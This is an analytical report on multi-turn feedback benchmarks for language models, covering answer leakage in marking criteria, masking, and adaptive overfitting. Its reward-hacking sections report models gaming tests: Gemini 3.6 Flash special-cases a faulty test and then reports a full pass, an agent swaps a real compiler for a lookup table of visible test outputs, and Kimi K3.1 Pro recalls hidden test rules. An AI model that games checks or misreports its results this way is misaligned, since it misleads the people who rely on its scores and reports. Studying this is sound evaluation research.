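Self-refinement changed the models' pass rates by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. The main exception was law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have done little refinement. It used 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after the first turn, and the share of criteria it met fell from 44.8% to 34.5%.

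Guided refinement also changed the models' ranking. GPT-5 had the second-best first answers but finished behind Qwen2.5-72B, which rose from 8.5% to 88.1%. GPT-5's remaining failures look more like missing or incomplete answers than failed attempts to follow the criteria. The published averages imply that it met only about 10% of the criteria on the problems it still failed at turn 5, compared with about 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The limit of 10,000 tokens per answer may have cut some of GPT-5's answers off.

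### How much comes from seeing the criteria?

Guided refinement tells a model that its answer is inadequate, what the marking criteria are and which ones it failed. To find out why self-refinement was so weak, Lee and colleagues ran another condition in which they gave two models the whole checklist after the first answer, without saying whether that answer met any of the criteria.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
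|---|---|---|
| First answer | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| Turn 5, no information | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| Turn 5, whole checklist, no verdicts | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| Turn 5, failed criteria named | 94.7% | 69.7% |

The checklist alone, which didn't criticize the model's answer, produced 71% of the guided gain for Gemini and 67% for Llama, so most of the guided gain need not reflect learning from criticism. Most of the checklist's gain came on the second turn.

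Lee and colleagues conclude that these models can refine their answers but struggle to identify what needs fixing. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that the models did better once they knew the marking criteria, which they had not seen when they wrote their first answers. Showing the checklist before the first answer would be a good way to tell the two explanations apart. If Gemini then scored about 70% straight away, its ability to revise would have little to do with the rise.

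In a third experiment, the feedback disclosed only half of each problem's criteria. Models accurately corrected the faults it disclosed but still struggled with the undisclosed half. Both halves applied to the same answers, with the same number of turns and the same amount of computation, so extra attempts can't easily explain the difference. If models had been using the feedback to rethink the whole answer, the undisclosed half should have improved noticeably too.

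The self-refinement results support the same conclusion. Over five turns, the average share of criteria that Claude Opus 4.1 met went from 64.5% to 64.8% when nothing was disclosed, but rose to 99.5% when the failed criteria were disclosed.

The newest models in these results date from September 2025. Leading models have improved a lot since, so the low scores for first answers and self-refinement may be out of date. Seeing the marking criteria would still give a newer model the same advantage, though it would need that advantage less if its first answers were better.

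### Some criteria contain the solution

How much a criterion gives away varies greatly. In one RefineBench essay question, students must analyse hate crimes using several passages. One criterion is whether the response identified the core phenomenon in Passage A. If a model fails it, the feedback shows where the problem is, but the model still has to work out what the phenomenon is.

A biology question, by contrast, lists eight numbered options and asks which three are correct. Each option pairs a type of mimicry, camouflage or warning signal with two species. There are 56 ways to choose three from eight, so a blind guess has a 1.8% chance of being right. Over five attempts, a guesser told only "wrong" each time would have at most an 8.9% chance. But one of the criteria contains the correct numbers, "1, 4, and 8". Any model that gets the answer wrong fails this criterion and then receives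 the answer in the next message.

This is presumably an oversight resulting from how the researchers made the checklists. Most of the source problems came with a reference answer but no marking scheme, so GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote criteria from the reference answer, and the researchers revised them. The prompt asked for very specific criteria, including particular intermediate conclusions, but told the models not to write items that just check whether some piece of the reference answer appears. Six experts judged 96.1% of a sample of criteria appropriate for marking, but they weren't asked whether the criteria would give away too much as feedback, which even an excellent marking criterion can do.

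### Feeding security tests back to the programmer

Test results can disclose criteria too. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated whether models write programs that both work and resist attack. A typical task is to write a function that runs a user's system commands without letting the user slip in a harmful one. Some tasks give all the instructions at once, while others build the program over three requests.

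In the main evaluation, the models never saw the tests. In a small additional study, which the researchers call preliminary, the coding agent Aider received the ground-truth tests after writing its program. It could run them, read the results and rewrite the program up to three times. The table shows the share of programs that were both correct and secure. The blind-retry column, which isn't from the study, shows the most that one independent fresh attempt could achieve, calculated as 1 − (1 − p)² and assuming every task is equally hard for the model.

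| Model and type of task | No feedback | One blind retry, at most | One retry with tests | Up to three retries with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, single request | 67.2% | 89.2% | 94.7% | 98.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, single request | 63.4% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single request | 54.2% | 79.0% | 92.2% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o, single request | 55.9% | 80.6% | 78.2% | 84.3% |
| o3, three requests | 37.8% | 61.3% | 78.1% | 92.7% |
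| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three requests | 32.6% | 54.6% | 72.8% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, three requests | 19.5% | 35.2% | 76.4% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o, three requests | 26.9% | 46.6% | 45.9% | 60.2% |

With up to three retries, five of the eight scores passed 90%. For every model except GPT-4o, a single retry with the tests scored higher than the best average an independent retry could reach. But in Verma's experiment with short Python tasks, giving the model test results helped almost no more than telling it only that the program was wrong. Verma's models were smaller, but the difference in tasks probably matters too. When a statement fully describes what a program should do, a failed test mainly repeats information the model already has. In the security tasks, a failed test can reveal an attack that the model had missed.

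The figures for o3 support this explanation. Before any feedback, 21.8% of its programs for single requests worked but were insecure. Fixing every ordinary bug while leaving those programs unchanged would have raised its score to 78.2% at most, so the rise to 94.7% must include many security repairs.

A general warning helps much less. In another experiment, Rawal and colleagues included a summary of the likely weakness and ways to prevent it with the original request. On single requests, this raised o3's score from 48.4% to 53.1%, a gain of about five points, compared with 27.5 points from one retry with the actual tests. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of tasks and the warning came without a retry.

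The figure of about 99% in the final column means that o3 can nearly always repair a program once it has the tests for the attacks in question. It doesn't measure how often o3 writes secure code without those tests. This repair skill is valuable to a company that already has such tests, but for code that has to withstand unknown attacks, the 67.2% is closer to the relevant number.

### Masking the answer

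The obvious defence is to remove the answer from the feedback. Choi, Lee and colleagues did this in the mathematics and science experiments of *In-Place Feedback* (2025). GPT-5-mini read the student model's solution alongside the correct answer, pointed out the earliest serious error and suggested a fix. The researchers instructed it not to reveal the final answer, then removed any accidental disclosures.

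The researchers compared ordinary messages with "in-place" feedback. In the in-place version, GPT-5-mini replaces the faulty sentence in the student's solution with a corrected one and deletes the later text that depends on it. The student then continues from there. These are the shares of questions that two small models had solved by each point:

| Student and benchmark | First answer | Nine rounds of messages | Nine rounds of in-place feedback |
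|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, hard MATH problems | 55.0% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, hard MATH problems | 49.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPQA | 10.3% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, GPQA | 5.6% | 27.0% | 53.2% |

The GPQA questions had no multiple-choice options, so the students couldn't get these scores by elimination. Extra attempts must account for some of the gains. But Gemma went from solving one in eighteen of these graduate-level science questions to more than half while GPT-5-mini, a stronger model that knew the answers, wrote corrections into its solutions. Over nine rounds, GPT-5-mini could have supplied most of the difficult steps without ever stating a final answer.

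Choi and colleagues wanted to simulate an expert working with a model, and for that purpose it is fine if the expert supplies difficult steps. Their user study also found that people were less tired and more satisfied when they could edit the text directly. But even with the masking, the final scores don't measure what the students could have worked out themselves.

They didn't mask anything in the logic puzzles. A message might read "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice", and each round corrected up to four cells of the grid. At that rate, seven rounds could fill in all 25 cells of a five-by-five puzzle. The researchers also tested a weaker message, "the name of House 1 is not Alice", which again only eliminates a wrong answer. With five names, four remain possible for that cell, although the other clues may rule out more.

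### A hint can give the key step

RefineBench has a good example of what masking misses. A marble starts in bin 0 of an endless row of numbered bins. Every second it jumps i bins left or right, with probability (1/3)ⁱ for each direction. A portal in bin 2025 lets it escape, and a torch in bin 2024 melts it. What is the chance that it escapes, given that it eventually either escapes or melts?

The problem looks terrible, because there are infinitely many bins and infinitely many jumps from each. The key is to notice that the chance of escape is the same from every bin below 2024. Call it a. It is also the same from every bin above 2025, where we can call it b. Looking one jump ahead from bins 2023 and 2026 then gives

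a = a/2 + 1/9 + b/18

b = b/2 + a/18 + 1/3

A school pupil could solve these two equations and find that a is 3/10. One criterion is that the response recognises that the chance is constant, or at least linear, away from the portal and the torch. Another gives the two ranges of bins. A filter that searched the feedback for "3/10" would remove nothing, even though the feedback reveals nearly all the mathematical insight.

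Telling the feedback writer to keep hints small isn't very reliable either. The interviewer in the software experiment by Rontogiannis and colleagues was told to do so and still named the function, dataset and configuration to use. A length limit would help only a little, since a hint as short as "the chance is constant below bin 2024" can still reveal a lot.

A stricter limit is to choose every message from a fixed list, as programming contests do with verdicts such as "wrong answer" and "time limit exceeded". Six possible verdicts over four rounds give at most 6⁴, or 1,296, records. For all but very short programs, the chance of a correct blind guess is so small that multiplying it by 1,296 makes no practical difference. For a four-option question, even a list of two verdicts gives away too much. Fixed verdicts also leave out the kind of explanation that a colleague or customer would give,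 so the test no longer measures how well a model uses explanations.

Testers can also audit the messages after the run. Cupiał and colleagues had a model look for comments that made a task trivial. An auditor looking at one comment at a time can miss a solution spread over several. What counts as trivial also depends on the student, and a strong auditor may not notice how much a hint helps a weak student. Giving the same messages to a model far too weak to solve the tasks would be a more direct check. If its score jumps, the messages probably contain a lot of the solution.

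### Following stated requirements is useful

Guided refinement is a legitimate ability to test, because people who ask a model for a revision often state what they want changed. Following such requests can also be difficult. Llama 3.1 8B passed only 30.1% of the RefineBench problems after four rounds of very specific feedback, and the smallest Llama model in the test passed 1.8%.

Newer models can still struggle to correct their errors after detailed feedback. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for using software tools under many constraints, tells a model in detail which constraints it has broken. The paper calls the revision that follows self-refinement, but this report classes it as guided refinement. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at it than the other models. Some models still failed to correct all their errors in choosing and calling tools, and they corrected their behaviour and final responses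 less successfully. Extra reasoning helped some models and hurt others, which the paper attributes to models sticking with a wrong approach. *Feedback Friction* (2025) likewise found that models often resist correction even when the feedback comes from a model with access to the right answer.

The conclusions a guided score supports depend on who could have written the feedback. A user can ask for an essay to use both passages without knowing how to write it, but in the marble problem, only someone who had already solved most of the problem could tell a model to use the fact that the marble's chance of escape is constant. RefineBench combines these two kinds of criteria in a single pass rate. Reporting them separately would show how much of the guided gain comes from feedback that a real user could give.

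The 98.4% supports the claim that Claude Opus 4.1 can turn a detailed list of unmet requirements into an answer that GPT-4.1 accepts, but not that it can find the faults in its own work. The model's self-refinement gain of 2.1 points is the relevant result for that.

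## Can scores rise because answers are fitted to the grader?

A grader stands in for something harder to measure. Tests stand in for whether a program works, and a model judge's score for what readers would think of an essay. When feedback discloses the criteria, the answer at least gets better, even if some of the improvement comes from the feedback rather than the model's ability. But feedback can also lead a model to an answer that scores higher but is no better than the last one, or even worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, although it often isn't deliberate.

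### Programs that pass only the reported tests

Real models write special cases for a single test, like the invented line for [5, 5, 3] in the first section. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding models worked on tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote a special case for that test in all 120 episodes. In a task about searching a sorted list, its program recognised the one list that the faulty test used and gave the answer that test wanted, but searched all other lists correctly. The model then reported a full pass. Kimi K3 broke the specification in 83 of 120 episodes, but in 70 of those it explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test.

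These rates are high partly because of the experiment's design. The tests were wrong, so no correct program could pass, and a model had to either leave the test failing or break the specification. The experiment doesn't measure how often models write special cases when the tests are right.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used tasks where a correct program passes everything. Coding agents had to build 30 systems from scratch, from a small text parser to an operating system. The agents could run a set of visible tests as often as they liked, while a second set, the held-back tests, never informed the feedback. The visible tests for a database check one feature at a time, such as joining two tables or grouping rows. The held-back tests combine these features in one query, which the specification also requires. The measure is

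gap = visible pass rate − held-back pass rate

The most extreme case came from a task to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. One agent built a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-back ones. Later in the same run, it produced a program that only looked up stored outputs for the visible tests. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-back ones, and the search procedure chose it because its visible score was higher. In an evaluation of feedback graded on the visible tests, the change would count as a 44-percentage-point gain.

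Such blatant tricks were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-back ones. Its visible score was just as misleading, even though the agent hadn't tried to fool the grader.

All the models eventually passed nearly all the visible tests, so a leaderboard based on those tests would have shown them as almost equal. Their scores on the held-back tests differed widely, and the weaker models scored lower. Gaps also tended to be larger on bigger tasks. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference program had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with over 25,000. Most of the feedback experiments described so far used short functions, where this problem is probably milder.

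### What the gap measures

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad because a test that combines features is harder than a test of one feature. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 90% of the time, and a held-back test needs three features at once. If the errors are independent, the program passes about 73% of those tests, so it has a gap of 17 points without any fitting to the grader.

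In a case study, they tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without using SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-back ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all its failures were on 61 deliberately invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. It accepted most of them because its developers had relied on a well-known suite of over 900 C programs that never tests whether a compiler rejects invalid code.

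The true gap may be larger. Of the 299 held-back tests, 150 came from the same suite that had guided the compiler's development, and the compiler passes that whole suite. This implies a score of about 66% on the other 149 tests.

The gap sometimes narrowed when the visible set included tests that combine features. On the database task, it fell from 35 to 9 points, though that task has only 11 held-back tests, so the change equals about three tests. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved. Zhao and colleagues think some of these combinations are simply hard to program. The gap can also shrink because harder visible tests lower the visible score, so it is safer to track the held-back score from turn to turn than the gap alone.

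### More turns, more fitting

In *SpecBench*, the gap didn't reliably close over a longer search, and the worst cases often got worse. If agents had started with brittle programs and gradually repaired them, the gap should have closed.

An appendix to the paper has a clearer example from code for graphics processors (GPUs). The models Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each had 100 steps to speed up 43 small pieces of code. During the search, they received the speed of each piece run on its own. The held-back measure was the speed of training a whole model that used the piece. The share of tasks that improved on the visible measure exceeded the share that improved on the held-back one by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100.

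Across the experiment, 73.8% of the optimisations improved only the visible measure. Some of these were probably real improvements that were too small to detect. If a piece of code accounts for 2% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves 1%, which measurement noise could easily hide. Longer searches also find more of these tiny improvements, so part of the widening would happen even without fitting to the grader. Still, a developer who looked only at the visible speed-ups would have greatly overestimated the progress.

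The researchers also asked the models to review their own search history for signs of reward hacking. When the models did this after every new best score, the share of visible-only improvements fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the GPU tasks, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a second benchmark, in which models design algorithms for scheduling and packing.

### An essay and its judge

A model that judges essays can change its standards during a conversation, whereas a program's tests at least give the same result each time.

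Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Three human annotators scored each version using the same criteria, and no annotator read two versions of the same essay.

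The judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation, so the revisions did improve those. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or fell in the later ones. Anyone relying on the judge's scores would have counted several rounds of improvement that readers didn't see.

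Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge had the same blind spots because they were the same model. But a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one version at a time gave scores close to the human ones, even though it presumably had those blind spots too. So the inflation seems to have come mainly from the conversation, which showed the judge its own advice and the author's attempts to follow it. When the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the difference between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays per setting, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

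GPT-4 showed less inflation, and the scores humans gave it were still rising in the later rounds. Both models are now old, and the size of the effect may be quite different for current ones. A tester can easily avoid the part of the problem that comes from the conversation history by having a fresh judge mark each version without seeing it.

### Using up a test set

A participant can also fit answers to a grader without seeing any of the tests. For example, in a contest with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, a participant might submit a list of guesses and learn only what share is right. A list of coin flips scores about 50%, give or take 0.8 percentage points, and the best of 1,000 such lists will probably score about 52.6% by luck alone.

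The participant can do much better by combining the lists. About 500 of the 1,000 will have scored above 50%. For each label, the participant submits whatever answer most of those 500 lists gave. Each of them agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, by about 0.6 points on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages. These are approximate expected scores for different numbers of random lists:

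| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Combined list | Combined list on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 52.2% | 55% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71% | 50% |

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) simulated this attack with 4,000 labels that counted towards the leaderboard score and 8,000 that didn't. The leaderboard score became more misleading as submissions accumulated, while the final list of answers was right about half the time on the other 8,000. They prove that the false gain is on the order of √(k/n) for k submissions and n labels. Rounding the published scores to the nearest whole percentage point wouldn't prevent this gain with a test set of this size.

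Using earlier scores to fit answers to the grader is called adaptive overfitting. A test set gives a fair estimate of a program's performance if the program was chosen without looking at the test set. Once the scores of earlier programs influence the next one, the choice depends on the test set's own quirks. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that correcting for testing many programs is easy if the list is fixed in advance. The usual corrections fail when each program depends on earlier results.

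One of their arguments is a close relative of the limit on guessing from the previous section. If a program is chosen in advance, the chance that it scores at least ε above its true pass rate on n randomly drawn tasks is at most exp(−2ε²n). As before, M possible feedback records allow at most M final programs, so

chance that the final score is at least ε too high ≤ M × exp(−2ε²n)

With 4,000 tasks and an ε of 5 points, the exponential is about two in a billion. Each yes-or-no answer about the test set doubles M, which doubles the limit. After 10 answers, M is 1,024 and the limit is about two in a million. After 20 answers the limit is 0.2%, and after 30 it exceeds 100%, so the formula no longer guarantees anything.

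Evolved benchmarks are much smaller than this. LiveCodeBench-Plus has 91 tasks, and at that size the limit is already 63% before any feedback. These are worst-case limits, and a typical developer will do less damage, but a benchmark that small has little protection against repeated use.

### Limiting the feedback

The formula also suggests keeping M small as a remedy. Suppose an organiser sets five score milestones and says only whether each submission has reached the next one. Over 1,000 submissions there can be at most five "yes" answers, so there are about 8 × 10¹² possible records, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ if yes-or-no answers were unrestricted. With 4,000 tasks, the chance that the final score is at least 7 points too high is then under 0.01%, however the participant uses the answers.

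Blum and Hardt's Ladder works in a similar way. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so participants learn almost nothing from small lucky improvements. The bound on its worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With 4,000 labels, going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises that bound by only about 13%.

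Dwork and colleagues' method, called Thresholdout, assumes that developers have their own training data. They submit a result from that data, and the system checks it against the held-back data. If the two are close, the system confirms this and reveals nothing more. Otherwise, it returns a number with random noise added. Developers who rarely overfit can therefore check a huge number of results.

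A participant with several accounts can get around such limits. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that tests dozens of model versions under different names would have the same advantage.

Current benchmarks use rougher versions of these ideas. *Continual-ARC* (2026), which tests how well agents learn new games, rounds its reported results, caps each submitter's runs per season and can retire its games. Its developers accept that only fresh rules for every run would remove the problem entirely.

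In practice, adaptive overfitting can be mild. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle machine-learning competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams and found little sign of overfitting. The leading submissions did slightly better on the private labels than on the public ones. One likely reason is that people mostly use a leaderboard to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best, which is roughly what the Ladder enforces. An automated agent that runs the tests after every edit and responds to each small change in the score is more likely to overfit than these teams were.

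### When held-back scores rise too

Fitting can't explain every gain. In İşcan's experiment, for example, successful repairs also had to pass tests that never appeared in the prompt.

*MURPHY* (2025) trained small models to revise programs using test results, giving a failed attempt credit if it led to a successful revision. During evaluation, models revised their programs using visible tests and stopped once these passed, but hidden tests determined the score. With up to five attempts, Qwen3-4B gained 4.38 points on medium LiveCodeBench problems and 4.20 on hard ones from this training. If the training had only taught the model to satisfy visible tests, its hidden-test score shouldn't have risen. However, these figures compare training methods, so they don't measure how much any one model gained from revising.

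By contrast, the high scores in Rawal and colleagues' security experiment could partly reflect fitting to the grader, because the agent could run the tests used to score its final program. Measuring how much would require testing the program against attacks withheld from the agent.

### Models that know the hidden tests

Held-back tests can separate real improvement from fitting only if the model hasn't seen them, but agents sometimes find the tests or the solutions during a run. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that blocking a site that hosts many benchmarks reduced performance by about 15%. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* now gives zero credit to runs in which agents do this and requires a record of the agent's actions for every pass.

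It is harder to police what a model learned in training. In July 2026, LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reported that the model kept reasoning about a "grader" in biology tasks, even when there was none. This suggests that it habitually works towards a marking scheme, but not that it knows any particular one.

The evidence from November is more serious. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes Schaeffer and Räuker's study of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. In 23.3% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, the model stated rules that existed only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Kimi K3 never did this. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro still followed the old rule.

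The paper's replication found the same pattern at a lower rate. While solving 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on nine and Kimi K3 on one. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 and six out of 66. An automatic judge identified these cases, and some may be good guesses. In one, the model was asked to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach and listed the exact range that the hidden tests allowed for each of the four voices. Music textbooks give standard ranges, so this example isn't conclusive by itself. It is much harder to explain a rule as a guess when it persists after the task has changed.

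Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot, the model's developer, reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The recall rates don't show how many of those points depend on hidden rules, because the model might have solved some of the affected tasks anyway.

In a feedback test, recall can make fitting look like real improvement, because if a model knows the held-back rules, its visible and held-back scores can rise together and leave no gap. Changing the tasks can expose this problem. The paper also compared 89 software tasks with slightly modified versions that had updated tests. On the modified versions, K3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, so recall may not explain the whole drop, but a score that depends on the original filenames or starting code is poor evidence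 of general programming skill.

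## Does skill at using feedback carry over to new tasks?

Extra attempts, revealed criteria and weak graders can all raise a score, but part of the rise may still come from a real skill at using feedback. Such a skill should appear across different tasks and sources of feedback. Training should also carry over, so a model trained to use comments on algebra should get better at using test results in programming. In the experiment with thirteen students and thirteen teachers, gains depended much more on the student than on the teacher. This fits the idea of a general skill, but much of the difference between students also appeared without feedback.

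### Good feedback that models don't use

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave five models close to ideal help and measured how far they still fell short. They tested three Llama models, plus Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The models had up to ten attempts at each question, drawn from nine tasks: competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), multi-subject exams (MMLU and MMLU Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA) and two kinds of five-digit multiplication. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini read the correct answer, plus a full solution if there was one, and explained the mistake. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation.

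The researchers compared each solver's score with its attainable score, which is what it would get if it made full use of the feedback. The attainable score is below 100% because GPT-4.1 mini's comments were sometimes wrong or missed the point. Every solver levelled off below its attainable score, usually after two to four rounds of quick improvement. After ten attempts, even the best were 15% to 25% short on AIME and 3% to 8% short on GPQA. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model got above 20% when it had to multiply as if the numbers were in base 16.

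More informative feedback helped. Llama 4 Maverick solved 22 of AIME's 30 problems with GPT-4.1 mini's comments, compared with 14 when it was told only that its answer was wrong. It may have solved some of the eight extra problems because the comments gave away parts of the solution, which GPT-4.1 mini had access to.

However, the test must measure more than disclosure, as the multiple-choice questions show best. Ten attempts are enough to get full marks by elimination on MMLU, which has four options per question, and on MMLU Pro, which has up to ten. Instead, the models often returned to the same one or two options, and they left questions unsolved even when they also received expert comments.

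Broken tasks also probably don't explain most of the shortfall. Every model should fail a question with a wrong answer key, but Jiang and colleagues found little overlap between the questions that different models got stuck on.

OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors that Claude never fixed on four of the tasks. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the model failed to act on it. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. However, some of these percentages are based on very few questions. The split on GPQA with extended thinking was 85.7% to 14.3%, which could be six questions and one. The label is also too broad, because a model that is told which step of a base-16 multiplication is wrong might accept the correction completely and still get the answer wrong.

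Models fall short partly because they repeat answers that have already failed, as in Verma's experiment with failed programs. Increasing the randomness from one attempt to the next helped little. Having the model write 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed worked better, but scores still fell short of the attainable level. The researchers found no clear link between getting stuck and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of steps in the solution. All the solvers date from 2025 or earlier, so the shortfall may well be smaller for current models.

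### When later turns bring new requirements

When a benchmark tests whether a model can correct its answer, the right answer is the same on every turn, so a lucky retry can always look like learning from feedback. Some newer benchmarks avoid this by changing the request between turns.

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 programming tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each, for a total of 227 rounds. The agent works in the same workspace throughout a task, so its earlier decisions affect later rounds. Each round adds, corrects or reverses a requirement, and the tests then check every requirement that still applies. If the agent fails a round, the run ends and all remaining rounds score zero.

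*Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt*, a summary of the benchmark, describes a task in which an agent writes a tool that builds software from several parts. In round 1, if one part fails, the tool should continue with any others that don't depend on it. In round 5, the user wants the tool to start nothing new after a failure, mark the parts it never started as "cancelled", and offer the old behaviour as an option. Repeating the round 1 request would never produce this program. The agent has to find everything in its code that relied on the old rule and change it without breaking the features from rounds 2 to 4.

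The main score, MT@4, gives credit for a round if at least one of four independent runs completes it. For comparison, the single-round score (SR) measures how often the agent completes a round when the reference solution has supplied all the earlier work.

| Agent | Across rounds (MT@4) | Single rounds (SR) | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0% | 76.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 74.4% | 38.5% |
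| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 78.9% | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2% | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 13.7% | 46.7% | 11.5% |

The scoring rule alone would create a gap between the two scores, though Shen and colleagues take the gap as a sign that agents have trouble maintaining their own work. Suppose an agent passes each round with a probability of 76.7%, no matter who wrote the earlier code. Over nine rounds, about the average length, a single run would score 33%, because no round after a failure counts. The best of four fully independent runs would score 69%. Real runs of the same agent probably tend to fail in the same places, so the expected score would lie between these figures, as Opus 4.7's 54.0% does. The change at the top of the ranking is also weak evidence, since Opus 4.6's lead on single rounds is five rounds out of 227.

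According to the summary, weaker agents mostly failed by not building what the user asked for. Those in the middle often added the new behaviour without fully removing the old, which accounted for 28.6% of their failures. The strongest agents got further but then broke things that had been working. *EvoWeb* (2026), which has 320 requests across 32 web applications, likewise found that integrating new work with old is harder than adding a new function.

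*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with ordinary conversation. In its benchmark, EvolIF, a simulated user adds, changes and drops requirements, switches topic and sometimes returns to an earlier one. A program or a judge model checks each reply, and the conversation ends after three failures in a row. The user can always ask for something more, so scores have no fixed maximum.

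GPT-5 came first of ten models, averaging 14 fully successful turns in conversations that averaged 19.3 turns. The paper describes this as sustaining 14 turns, but GPT-5's longest unbroken run averaged 8.8. Llama 4 Maverick came last, averaging 3.9 successful turns in total.

GPT-5 failed about 27% of its turns. If those failures had fallen at random, three in a row would have been rare and the average conversation would have lasted about 68 turns. The failures must therefore have come in clusters, and GPT-5 did succeed on only 29% of the turns that followed a failure. Clustering would make sense if requirements pile up, or if a requirement the model can't meet stays in force for several turns.

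These benchmarks measure whether a model can follow new instructions while keeping to the old ones, which it can't do just by retrying the original request. They don't measure learning from criticism, because in EvoCode-Bench a failed run stops, and in EvolIF the user follows a script regardless of whether the last reply was right.

### What multi-turn training improves

If using feedback is a skill, training should improve it. *MURPHY* trained small models on programming problems with test results as feedback. Three other papers trained models on mathematics with written comments as feedback: *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) and two from Google DeepMind, *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026).

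| Study | First attempt | Gain over turns | Were the test tasks new in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MURPHY* | Better | Mostly little change | No, other programming problems |
| Li and colleagues | Better | Unclear | Partly, science and general questions |
| Klissarov and colleagues | Better on mathematics | Better on mathematics | Yes, code, puzzles and games |
| Cook and colleagues | About the same as with ordinary training | Better | Yes, code after mathematics and the reverse |

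The difference between the two middle columns matters because any good training on programming problems should improve first attempts. *BenchEvolver*'s training improved them without any feedback turns. A higher final score after multi-turn training therefore doesn't mean the model has become better at revising.

As an example, the next table splits *MURPHY*'s results into the first-attempt score and the points gained on later attempts. Models had up to three attempts on HumanEval and MBPP and up to five on LiveCodeBench.

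| Model and problems | First attempt, before training | First attempt, after | Gain, before | Gain, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, HumanEval | 37.2% | 45.5% | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B, MBPP | 19.9% | 29.3% | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, HumanEval | 74.2% | 79.7% | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, MBPP | 43.5% | 44.7% | 10.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, HumanEval | 90.0% | 92.5% | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, MBPP | 52.1% | 53.3% | 18.8 | 20.0 |
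| Qwen3 4B, LiveCodeBench medium | 45.3% | 51.1% | 16.4 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, LiveCodeBench hard | 10.8% | 14.3% | 8.4 | 10.0 |

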